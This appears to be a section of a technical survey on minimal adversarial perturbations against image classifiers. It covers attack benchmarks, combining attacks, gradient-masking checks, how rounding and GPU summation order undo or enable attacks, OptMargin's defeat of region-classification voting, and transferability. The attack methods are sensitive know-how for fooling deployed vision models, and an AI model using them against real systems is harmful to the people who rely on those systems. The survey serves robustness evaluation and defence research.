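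The radius σ is hard to find. A formula gives a lower bound, but it requires the smallest gradient and the largest second derivative over a region around the boundary, which nobody can compute for a real network. Brau and colleagues instead estimated σ from test images as the smallest distance at which t exceeded ρd. They got 0.59 for an MNIST network, 0.58 for traffic signs, 0.13 for CIFAR-10 and 0.08 for Fashion-MNIST. Using the estimate doesn't require knowing d, because if t is below σ, then d is too.

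When the radius is estimated, the bound is no longer proven, and it occasionally fails. Brau and colleagues ran four attacks with perturbations limited to size t/ρ, which should never succeed inside the radius. None did on MNIST or the traffic signs, but a few did on CIFAR-10 and Fashion-MNIST. Their "true" distances were the smallest found by three attacks, so the actual distances may be smaller and the radius may be too large.

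Still, the method is cheap and rarely wrong. Inside the estimated radius, t/ρ exceeded the best known distance for 0.12% to 0.54% of images. CLEVER, which estimates a lower bound by sampling gradients near the input, did so for 32% to 67% when restricted to a similar amount of computation. (CLEVER normally uses about 500,000 gradients, so this was a test of speed more than of the method at its best.)

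### Comparing an attack with the best of many

When no lower bound is available, one can at least compare an attack with others on the same inputs. *AttackBench* takes the smallest change that any attack found for each input and uses these distances to plot robust accuracy against budget. It then measures how far a given attack's own curve lies above this best curve.

The score is a ratio of areas, but a sum over inputs is easier to follow. Let ε₀ be the budget at which the best curve reaches zero, which is the largest of the best distances. Then

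score = Σ(ε₀ − attack's distance) / Σ(ε₀ − best distance),

where the sums cover the correctly classified inputs and any distance above ε₀ counts as ε₀. Suppose the best distances for four inputs are 0.1, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.9, and an attack finds 0.2, 0.3, 0.8 and nothing for the last one. The score is (0.7 + 0.6 + 0.1 + 0) / (0.8 + 0.6 + 0.5 + 0), or 74%.

One very robust input can push every attack's score towards 100%. If the fourth input's best distance were 3 instead of 0.9, the same attack would score 7.7/8.2, or 94%, although its results on the other three inputs were no better. A gap of one percentage point may therefore matter. If the average best distance is a quarter of ε₀, for example, a score of 99% means that the attack's changes are on average 3% too large.

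*AttackBench* tested 102 implementations of 20 attacks, taken from six software libraries and the attacks' original code. It ran them with their default settings on five CIFAR-10 and four ImageNet models, allowing at most 2,000 forward and backward passes per image. Attacks with a fixed perturbation budget had to split these passes among ten runs. The search doubled or halved the budget between runs until it had bracketed the smallest successful one, then narrowed the range.

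σ-zero was the best ℓ0 attack on CIFAR-10, with an average score of 98.4%. In ℓ2, DDN and APGD tied at 92.9%, and in ℓ∞ a targeted version of APGD led with 97.6%. No attack scored 100% in any norm, so even the best ones missed some smaller changes that another attack had found. An attack with a high average can also do poorly on a particular model. DDN, for example, was not among the seven best ℓ2 entries on the k-winners-take-all model, which has misleading gradients.

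The same attack can give very different results in different libraries. On CIFAR-10 in ℓ1, APGD's original code scored 90.9% and the ART library's version scored 26%. ART's version restarted five times by default, so it used up its passes before trying smaller budgets. On ImageNet in ℓ2, the original code, which used cross-entropy, scored 36%, while another library's version, which used the DLR loss, scored 96%.

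*AttackBench* reports five programming errors in all. Three of them cause crashes:

- The original Brendel–Bethge code stops if any of its starting images is still correctly classified.
- One library's DeepFool uses an invalid index when a label equals the number of classes.
- Another library's ℓ0 version of FMN fails in its projection step.

Some implementations return the last image they tried instead of the best one, and unlike a crash, this fault gives the user no sign that something is wrong. *AttackBench* credits the 2022 paper *Indicators of Attack Failure* with demonstrating it. In the earlier linear example, DDN has a successful change of size 4.12 after 29 iterations. It then shrinks the radius, and its change after the 30th iteration, of size 3.91, fails. An implementation that stopped there and returned its last image would report that the attack had found nothing. *AttackBench*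 avoids this by recording the best image itself.

Cinà, Pintor and colleagues (2025) conclude in *Evaluating the Evaluators* that people should check an implementation before relying on it, particularly where regulation such as the European AI Act requires evidence of robustness.

### Combining attacks under a query limit

If no attack is best on every input, an evaluator can run several and keep the smallest change. AutoAttack does a version of this for a fixed budget. It runs APGD with cross-entropy, targeted APGD with the DLR loss, targeted FAB, and Square, which tries random square-shaped changes without using gradients. Each attack runs only on the images where the earlier ones failed. AutoAttack needs no tuning and has become the standard test for ranking defences, but it gives only one point on the curve of robust accuracy against budget.

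Scionis and colleagues combined minimum-norm attacks to estimate the whole curve. They used FMN, ALMA, DDN, PDGD, PDPGD, σ-zero and a new version of APGD, each for the norms it supports. They also ran the attacks against each of the nine most probable wrong classes and, where an attack allowed it, from five random starting points.

Their new version, APGD_min, avoids rerunning APGD at one budget after another. It gives each image its own radius and adjusts it during the run, much as FMN does. The step length grows and shrinks with the radius. At set checkpoints, the attack can halve its step and return to the best adversarial example so far.

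Each run could use up to 1,000 queries, with a forward pass and a backward pass counting as one query each. Running the whole pool at that limit gives the smallest change that anything in the pool found for each image, which Scionis and colleagues call the attack frontier. This takes too much computation for routine use, so they looked for a combination that needs less and still comes close to the frontier.

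They chose the combination greedily, starting with no attacks. Each step considers every way of giving one run more queries, in multiples of 100, and picks the option that raises the average *AttackBench* score most per added query. If 400 queries for one attack would add 8 points and 1,000 for another would add 12, it picks the first, because 0.02 points per query is more than 0.012. They saved the combinations at totals of 4,000, 8,000 and 12,000 queries per image, and each extends the one before.

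DDN tied for first place in ℓ2 in *AttackBench* but received no queries in the ℓ2 combinations, presumably because ALMA, PDGD and APGD_min already found the perturbations it could find. In ℓ∞, random restarts took 8,700 of the 12,000 queries. An attack is a useful addition to a pool if it succeeds where the others fail, and a high average score doesn't guarantee that.

### The comparison with AutoAttack

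Scionis and colleagues used 17 defended models to choose the combinations and kept 13 others for testing (eight for CIFAR-10 and five for ImageNet). They attacked 1,000 images per model. Average scores on the selection and test models differed by less than 0.4 percentage points, so the choices carried over well to new models of the same general kind.

To score AutoAttack over the whole curve, they ran it at ten budgets per model and joined the points with straight lines. They also compared robust accuracy at AutoAttack's usual budget for each norm, such as 8/255 in ℓ∞ on CIFAR-10. The table shows on how many of the 13 held-out models their combination matched or beat AutoAttack, with entries for 4,000, 8,000 and 12,000 queries in that order.

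| Norm | Whole curve | AutoAttack's usual budget |
|---|---|---|
| ℓ1 | 8, 12, 13 | 2, 7, 10 |
| ℓ2 | 12, 12, 12 | 13, 13, 13 |
| ℓ∞ | 9, 10, 10 | 4, 5, 5 |

The combinations were clearly better in ℓ2. With 12,000 queries, they lowered measured robust accuracy at the usual budget by 1.5 percentage points on average, and from 20.3% to 15.5% on one ImageNet model. In ℓ1, they were better only with the larger query limits.

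AutoAttack kept its lead in ℓ∞ at its usual budget, where it was stronger on eight of the 13 models even when the competing attack used 12,000 queries. The average difference was only 0.2 points. This is the setting for which most people use AutoAttack, so there is little reason to replace it for someone who needs only one number.

The whole-curve comparison also slightly favours the new combinations, because the frontier consists of results from their own pool, which excludes AutoAttack. Joining ten points with straight lines also makes AutoAttack's score worse than it should be wherever its true curve dips below a line.

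Query counts are harder to compare. AutoAttack stops attacking an image once it has fooled the model, so its average number of queries at one ℓ∞ budget ranged from 192 on the weakest held-out model to 6,691 on one of the strongest. The combinations have a fixed query limit but cover every perturbation budget in one run.

### A frontier is not a proven minimum

The 12,000-query combinations scored between 98.1% and 99.95% on the held-out models. These percentages measure closeness to the best result in the pool, and the true minimum may be smaller. On the earlier curve y = 2 − t²/2, a pool of seven gradient attacks that all started exactly at the origin would each return a distance of 2 and score 100%, although the true distance is 1.73.

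Real pools use restarts and different losses, so their attacks are less likely to all agree on a wrong answer. But every attack in this pool follows gradients, and Carlini and colleagues found that gradient descent could start in the wrong direction for most targets on the same image. Scionis and colleagues acknowledge that their pool does not faithfully test defences with masked gradients or non-differentiable parts.

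The same caution applies to a shortcut they recommend. They conclude that one can reject a new defence if its curve after, say, 4,000 queries already lies below an established defence's curve after 12,000, because more queries can only lower the new defence's curve. That is right within this benchmark, but the established defence's curve is also an upper bound, and a stronger attack might lower it further than the new one's.

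### When the budget changes the ranking

The curves for two defences can cross, so which one is more robust may depend on the budget. Scionis and colleagues found large shifts in the ranking of CIFAR-10 models in ℓ2. They also found that all ten ImageNet models moved by at least two places in the ranking as they varied the ℓ∞ budget.

Comparing models at a single budget can be misleading. On CIFAR-10, at the usual ℓ2 budget of 0.5, a model trained against ℓ∞ changes had a robust accuracy of 70.3%, while a model trained against ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ changes together had 58.9%. At larger budgets, the second model had the higher robust accuracy.

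Scionis and colleagues summarise a whole curve with a Defense Optimality Index. They take the largest distance that any model in their collection achieved on each image, then divide a model's average distance by the average of these largest distances. The model with 58.9% scores slightly higher on this index, at 60.4% against 59.5%. The index avoids the need to choose a budget by giving weight to every budget up to the largest, so someone who cares only about changes too small to see should look at the small-budget end of the curve instead.

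The choice of norm affects the ranking as much as the budget does. The CIFAR-10 model that ranked first of 20 in ℓ∞ came 13th in ℓ0, 14th in ℓ1 and 16th in ℓ2.

### A checking procedure

Someone who has found a small change and wants to know whether it is close to minimal can work through these checks, starting with the cheapest:

1. **Recompute the result.** Load the saved input, confirm that it is valid and that the model gives it a different class, and measure the change again. Then check whether a slightly shorter change also works.
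2. **Remove the size limit.** An untargeted attack with no limit should succeed on every input, since it could turn the image into a picture of something else. One library's Brendel–Bethge attack fooled CIFAR-10 models on only 38% of images in ℓ1 without a limit, which points to a fault in the attack or its settings.
3. **Take more steps.** Double the number of steps and compare distances input by input. If many of them shrink noticeably, the search had not converged.
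4. **Restart from different places.** Random points near the input are easy to try, but a start from an image of another class can reach parts of the boundary that they miss. Each run still needs enough steps, as ART's version of APGD shows.
5. **Change the target and the attack.** Aim at several wrong classes in turn, including some that rank low by logit, and use attacks that work in different ways. Keep the smallest change for each input.
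6. **Use a verifier** if the network is small enough, or if a lower bound would settle the question at hand.

Suppose these checks give distances of 0.50 from the first attack, 0.49 with more steps, 0.49 after ten restarts and 0.36 with another target. The first three distances agree closely, but all are at least a third too large, because the true minimum is at most 0.36. Agreement among runs is good evidence that a result is near the minimum only if the runs could have reached different parts of the decision boundary.

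### Testing for gradient masking

More steps and restarts don't help when there are errors near the input but the gradient doesn't lead to them. This is called gradient masking. For example, a gradient attack on the rounding defences mentioned earlier doesn't move from its starting point, so it finds no adversarial example, while an attack that uses only labels can still find the boundary.

Masking has fooled many researchers. By 2018, as Carlini and colleagues recount, attacks had broken seven of the defences accepted at that year's ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. Several signs give it away:

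- A label-only attack or plain random noise finds a smaller change than the gradient attack did. Gradients give an attacker extra information, so this should rarely happen.
- Measured robust accuracy rises with the budget. Every change allowed at a small budget is also allowed at a larger one, so the true curve can never rise.
- The gradient is exactly zero on many inputs, or the results change a great deal when the attacker rescales the logits or switches to another loss.

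The CIFAR-10 defence from the FAB tests clearly showed the last sign. Its measured robust accuracy fell sharply when PGD used rescaled logits and larger steps.

The remedy depends on the cause. If the problem is saturation, the attacker can use the logit margin or rescale the logits. For a step such as rounding, the attacker can run the real model forwards but replace the step with a smooth approximation when computing gradients. If the defence adds randomness, averaging gradients over many runs gives a steadier direction. If none of this works, the attacker can use a label-only attack, although its upper bound on the minimum perturbation may be loose for large images.

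## When the smallest change stops working

A minimal perturbation moves an input to a point where the model scores two classes almost equally, so a slight further change can restore the original label. In the earlier CIFAR-10 example, the boundary is flat and lies at an ℓ2 distance of 0.5. If the attack goes 2% too far, as DeepFool does on purpose, the altered image lies only 0.01 past the boundary. Random noise of length 5 typically moves an image towards or away from the boundary by about 0.09, so it returns the altered image to its original class 46% of the time. The same noise almost never changes the class of the unaltered image.

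Saving the image to a file, running the model on different hardware, or switching to another model can undo the attack in the same way.

### Rounding to whole pixel values

Suppose an image has two pixels, both at 100 on the usual 0-to-255 scale, and a linear classifier gives it the score

3x₁ + 4x₂ − 698 = 2.

The boundary is 2/5 = 0.4 away, and the smallest change that reaches it moves the two pixels from (100, 100) to (99.76, 99.68). Going 2% further lowers the score to −0.04 and changes the class. Saving the image to a file then rounds both values back to 100, which removes the attack. The smallest whole-number change that works lowers one pixel by 1, which is 2.5 times the true minimum.

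Carlini and Wagner's pixel-by-pixel repair would find that change, and it never failed in their tests. *DMS* (2024) rounds each value up or down according to the gradient. Here it would round both values down to 99, which also works and gives a change of size 1.41.

The ImageNet comparison of DeepFool and DDN suggested that real minimal changes are small enough for rounding to matter. The changes are uneven, though, so parts of them survive. *Measuring the Transferability of Adversarial Examples* (2019) argues that comparing unrounded minimal changes therefore has limited practical value, and *Walking on the Edge* (2019) treats rounding as part of the problem the attack has to solve.

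Rounding is not a defence, though, because on ImageNet Carlini and Wagner could get any label they chose by changing each pixel value by one level.

### The order of additions

Computers round the intermediate results of a sum, so the total can depend on the order of the terms. In 32-bit arithmetic, (100,000,000 + 1) − 100,000,000 gives 0, but (100,000,000 − 100,000,000) + 1 gives 1. Graphics processors (GPUs) add many numbers in parallel, and the order can differ between runs. Shanmugavelu, Taillefumier and colleagues (2025), in *Robustness of deep learning classification to adversarial input on GPUs*, tested whether a different order of addition alone can change a classification.

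They first tested a linear classifier with 1,000 inputs in 64-bit arithmetic, using points exactly on its boundary. Across all the orders they simulated, the computed score was off by up to 3 × 10⁻⁹ in either direction. They then moved the points away from the boundary in steps of 10⁻¹². Some order could still change the class until the points were 2.4 × 10⁻⁹ away. In 1,000 real runs per point, the class stopped changing at 0.7 × 10⁻⁹. These distances are much smaller than even a minimal perturbation, but they grow at lower precision.

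An attacker who shares the GPU can influence the order by running other work on it. Shanmugavelu and colleagues ran matrix multiplications in a separate process and searched for the matrix size that best pushed the result towards a chosen class. For inputs close to the boundary, this produced the chosen class at least 82.7% of the time.

They also tested graph neural networks, which classify items partly by adding up information from linked items. They trained 100 ten-layer networks on CORA, a dataset of linked scientific papers, and ran each one 10,000 times, counting an item as misclassified if any run got it wrong. For the competing workload, an item counted as misclassified only if at least 75% of 1,000 runs got it wrong. The table gives the average number of correct answers out of 500, and its last column comes from a gradient search for the most harmful order.

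| Input | Fixed order | Ordinary repeated runs | Competing workload | Worst order found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 405 | 405 | 403 | 402 |
| Random noise, size 0.1 | 402 | 402 | 389 | 383 |
| Attack on the logit margin, size 0.01 | 316 | 316 | 303 | 298 |

Ordinary reruns did not change these averages. The competing workload reduced the number of correct answers under the margin attack by 13, or 2.6 percentage points. The paper's headline figure is 4.6%, which does not match these counts. At several other attack sizes, no order changed the average.

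Arithmetic errors affect proofs as well as attacks. According to *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* (2026), the 2025 verification competition found that the same verification can give different results on different hardware. A lower bound that nearly equals the size of a successful change is therefore worth checking again.

### How much noise an altered image can take

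Bell, Glickenstein and colleagues (2024), in *Persistent Classification*, measured fragility directly by adding Gaussian noise to an image many times and recording how often its class stayed the same. An image's 0.7-persistence is the largest noise level σ (the standard deviation per entry) up to which at least 70% of the noisy copies keep its class.

If the boundary is flat and lies at ℓ2 distance d from an image, a copy with Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ keeps the image's class with probability Φ(d/σ). That probability falls to 0.7 when σ reaches about 1.9d, so persistence is proportional to d, and an image that has barely crossed the boundary has almost no persistence.

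| Network and data | Natural images | Adversarial images |
|---|---|---|
| VGG-16, ImageNet | 0.0146 | 0.0011 |
| AlexNet, ImageNet | 0.0155 | 0.0049 |
| Convolutional, 32 channels, MNIST | 0.78 | 0.084 |
| Two hidden layers of 200 units, MNIST | 0.73 | 0.56 |
| Single layer, strong weight penalty, MNIST | 1.92 | 12.22 |

The ImageNet rows cover goldfinch pictures that several attacks had pushed towards other classes. On VGG-16, the natural images tolerated about 13 times as much noise as the attacked ones. Most of those attacks did not minimise the size of the change, so fragility isn't limited to minimal perturbations. Larger changes did help, though. The attack with the largest average change reached a persistence of 0.0018 on VGG-16, against 0.0012 for two attacks with smaller changes.

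The last row is an exception. A single-layer network has nearly flat boundaries, so the high persistence suggests that the attack pushed those images well past the boundary and that the perturbations were probably far from minimal.

Bell and colleagues also followed the straight line from a natural image to its adversarial version. Persistence dropped suddenly around the point where the line crossed the decision boundary. With a flat boundary, it would fall steadily to zero at the crossing and then recover at the same rate. They take the sudden drop as a sign that the boundary curves in favour of the natural class, which agrees with the curvature Fawzi and colleagues measured. If the boundary bends away from the original image, sideways noise tends to carry a barely altered image back into its original class.

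### Paying for a margin

The obvious remedy is to go further past the boundary. Carlini and Wagner's attack has a confidence setting for this, written k here. With k = 0, the penalty stops once the class changes. With a larger k, it continues until the new class leads by k in logits. In the earlier linear example, where the score was 20 and the weights had length 5, the required change has size

(20 + k) / 5 = 4 + k/5,

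so k = 5 makes the change 25% larger. Doubling all the logits would halve the extra distance, so the same k can buy very different margins on two models.

A lead in logits is only an indirect guarantee against noise. He, Li and Song (2018), in *Decision Boundary Analysis of Adversarial Examples*, built that requirement into an attack called OptMargin. It minimises

‖δ‖² + c · (ℓ₁ + … + ℓ₂₀),

where each ℓᵢ is Carlini and Wagner's penalty computed at a slightly different point, x + δ + vᵢ. Nineteen of the vᵢ are random, mutually perpendicular changes of equal length, and the last is zero. The attack therefore looks for a small δ that still works after any of the 19 disturbances.

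He and colleagues attacked region classification, a defence by Cao and Gong that samples points from a small cube around the input and returns the most common label. They used 100 samples, from cubes extending 0.3 in each direction for MNIST and 0.02 for CIFAR-10, on pixel scales from 0 to 1. The table gives sizes as root-mean-square changes per entry, on a scale of 0 to 1 for MNIST and 0 to 255 for CIFAR-10. The networks had ordinary training.

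| Attack | MNIST: size | MNIST: accuracy of the vote | CIFAR-10: size | CIFAR-10: accuracy of the vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 99% | 0 | 93% |
| Carlini–Wagner, k = 0 | 0.073 | 95% | 0.82 | 71% |
| OptMargin | 0.158 | 1% | 1.13 | 5% |
| Carlini–Wagner, k = 40 | 0.214 | | 2.86 | |

Every near-minimal example fooled the network when it classified the image directly, but the vote corrected most of them. OptMargin defeated the vote with changes 2.2 times as large as the near-minimal ones on MNIST and 1.4 times as large on CIFAR-10. On 450 ImageNet images, it roughly doubled the size of the change and cut the vote's accuracy from 64% to 16%.

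If the boundary is flat, each disturbance runs almost parallel to it, and the most harmful of 19 typically moves the image back by about 1.84 times the disturbance's length divided by √n. A margin that offsets this would add 0.27 on CIFAR-10 and 0.02 on MNIST, in the table's units. The actual increases were 0.31 and 0.085, so the CIFAR-10 boundary behaved almost as if it were flat and the MNIST boundary did not. The votes also fit this. At a flat boundary, votes on a barely altered image would split almost evenly, and CIFAR-10's 71% is much closer to an even split than MNIST's 95%.

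Requiring high confidence can also make the attack fail. On adversarially trained networks, k = 40 succeeded on only 28% of MNIST images and 73% of CIFAR-10 images, while k = 0 and OptMargin succeeded on all of them. The code returned nothing if it did not reach the requested lead, even if it had found a weaker adversarial example.

### Looking beyond a small ball

OptMargin's examples survive small disturbances, but their wider surroundings still differ from those of natural images. To compare these surroundings, He and colleagues moved outwards from each image in random, mutually perpendicular directions (1,000 on CIFAR-10, and 784 both ways on MNIST) and recorded where the predicted class first changed and what it changed to.

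Most directions around near-minimal examples soon led back to the original class. OptMargin's examples were farther from the decision boundary and had a more varied set of neighbouring classes, but they were still closer to the boundary than natural images. On MNIST, no single threshold on the minimum or median distance could separate these examples from natural images. A small neural network that used all the distances and the shares of the most common neighbouring classes did much better. Its accuracy was at least 90.4% on MNIST and 96.4% on CIFAR-10 with whichever classifier, ordinary or adversarially trained, gave the better result.

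That detector depends heavily on being trained on the attack it has to detect. When He and colleagues trained it only on near-minimal MNIST examples, it missed 74% of the examples OptMargin produced. Collecting the distances also took up to 70 seconds per image. He and colleagues did not test an attack designed to imitate a natural image's surroundings.

### Why a change may fail on another model

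In Szegedy and colleagues' MNIST tests, minimal changes rarely fooled a second network until they were enlarged. A linear example shows how little extra length may be needed. For the earlier classifier 3x₁ + 4x₂ − 5, the smallest change that reaches the boundary moves (3, 4) to (0.6, 0.8). A second classifier, 4x₁ + 3x₂ − 4, also has a score of 20 at (3, 4) and a boundary 4 away. Its score at (0.6, 0.8) is still 0.8, so the same change doesn't fool it. The two normals are 16 degrees apart, and making the change 4.2% longer would fool both classifiers. If the normals were 60 degrees apart, the change would have to be twice as long.

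Raising the confidence setting, k, has the same effect. Carlini and Wagner trained two MNIST networks on separate halves of the data and attacked one of them. The share of adversarial examples that also fooled the other network rose steadily with k and came close to 100% at k = 20. Reaching that rate against a defensively distilled network required k = 40.

How well an adversarial example transfers to other models depends on the direction of the change as well as its length. Huang, Katsman and colleagues (2019), in *Enhancing Adversarial Example Transferability with an Intermediate Level Attack*, argue that attacks overfit to the source model, the one used to compute the change. Their method measures how an existing adversarial example changes the output of one middle layer. It then searches, within a fixed ℓ∞ limit, for an image that moves this output as far as possible in the same direction.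 The table gives the accuracy of three other CIFAR-10 networks on examples made with a ResNet-18, so lower numbers mean better transfer.

| Original attack | SENet-18 | DenseNet-121 | GoogLeNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini–Wagner | 85% | 84% | 91% |
| Carlini–Wagner, modified | 42% | 42% | 57% |
| Fixed-budget with momentum | 34% | 35% | 45% |
| Fixed-budget with momentum, modified | 31% | 30% | 38% |

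Carlini–Wagner examples barely affected the other networks, which were about 95% accurate without an attack. Much of the improvement in the second row may come from larger perturbations, because the modified image can use the whole limit. The fixed-budget attack was already designed to do damage within its limit, and the modification improved it by only 3 to 7 points.

*Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2026) compared over a hundred transfer attacks under the same conditions. The untargeted attacks mostly used a ResNet-50 as the source and an ℓ∞ limit of 16/255 on 1,000 ImageNet-style images. A ten-step gradient attack fooled the ResNet-50 on 99.6% of images, a VGG-16 on 36.5% and a vision transformer on 7.5%. A single gradient step fooled the ResNet-50 on only 49.2% but the VGG-16 on 54.6%. More optimisation therefore improved the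 attack on the source but weakened its transfer to the VGG-16, although the single step also moves nearly every pixel by the full limit.

The intermediate-level attack averaged 37.7% across 13 models and defences, about the same as the momentum attack's 38.3%. A newer method that looks for regions where the loss stays high all around the altered image averaged 77.5%, and another newer method that combines random image transformations with random disturbances averaged 91.2%. Like OptMargin, both require success at many nearby points. *Seeking Flat Minima over Diverse Surrogates for Improved Adversarial Transferability* (2025) combines the search for flat regions with several source models.

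In *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026) link transfer to perturbation size more directly. They attacked a CIFAR-10 ResNet-50 and gave each successful example to four networks of the same design, trained from different random starting weights. They measured how much the four networks' average output changed, as a fraction of the usual difference between images of the two classes. When perturbations were limited to 1/255, this fraction was below 0.1 for 64.3% of the examples, so these perturbations exploited weaknesses largely specific to the attacked network. The share fell to 39.6% at 3/255, 14.5% at 5/255 and 0.2% at 8/255.

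They also made examples, with changes limited to 16/255, that were designed to fool one network but not the others. Random flips, crops, small rotations and colour shifts returned 86% of these to their original label, compared with about 5% of ordinary adversarial examples at the same limit. Adversarial examples can therefore be both fragile and poor at transferring between networks even when the changes are large.

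Evidence from outside image recognition is mixed. In malware detection, *Beyond the Efficiency-Efficacy Dilemma* (2026) found that single-step changes transferred better than iterated ones from a neural network to a random forest. However, its main score divides success on the target by success on the source, which favours attacks that are weak on the source. In network intrusion detection, *Robustness Evaluation and Detection of Transferable Adversarial Attacks in ML-Based NIDS* (2026) ranks DeepFool among the three attacks that transferred best, with median success rates of 82% to 88%. Carlini–Wagner's ℓ2 attack averaged 47%. DeepFool may have transferred well because it often overshoots the minimum perturbation, but the comparison does not isolate the effect of perturbation size.

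### Choosing the size for the purpose

To measure how close a model is to an error, a search should look for the smallest change, with the confidence setting k at zero. Any added margin inflates the distance, and a strict one can make vulnerable images look safe, as with the 72% of MNIST images on which the search failed at k = 40. The search should target the whole system, including any rounding or voting. For region classification, the relevant boundary is where the vote changes, and the near-minimal examples in He and colleagues' test gave little information about it.

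An altered input needs a larger change if it has to keep working under new conditions, and how much larger depends on those conditions. For a saved image, rounding, repairing and retesting the file may be enough. For random noise of length 5 in the opening example, going 0.21 past the boundary instead of 0.01 would raise the chance of keeping the new class from 54% to 99%, at a total size of 0.71. Against an unknown model, the attacker can't calculate the margin, so it makes sense to use the whole size limit and optimise over several source models. Class-mean shifts and universal perturbations are also larger, but so that the same change can be reused on many inputs.
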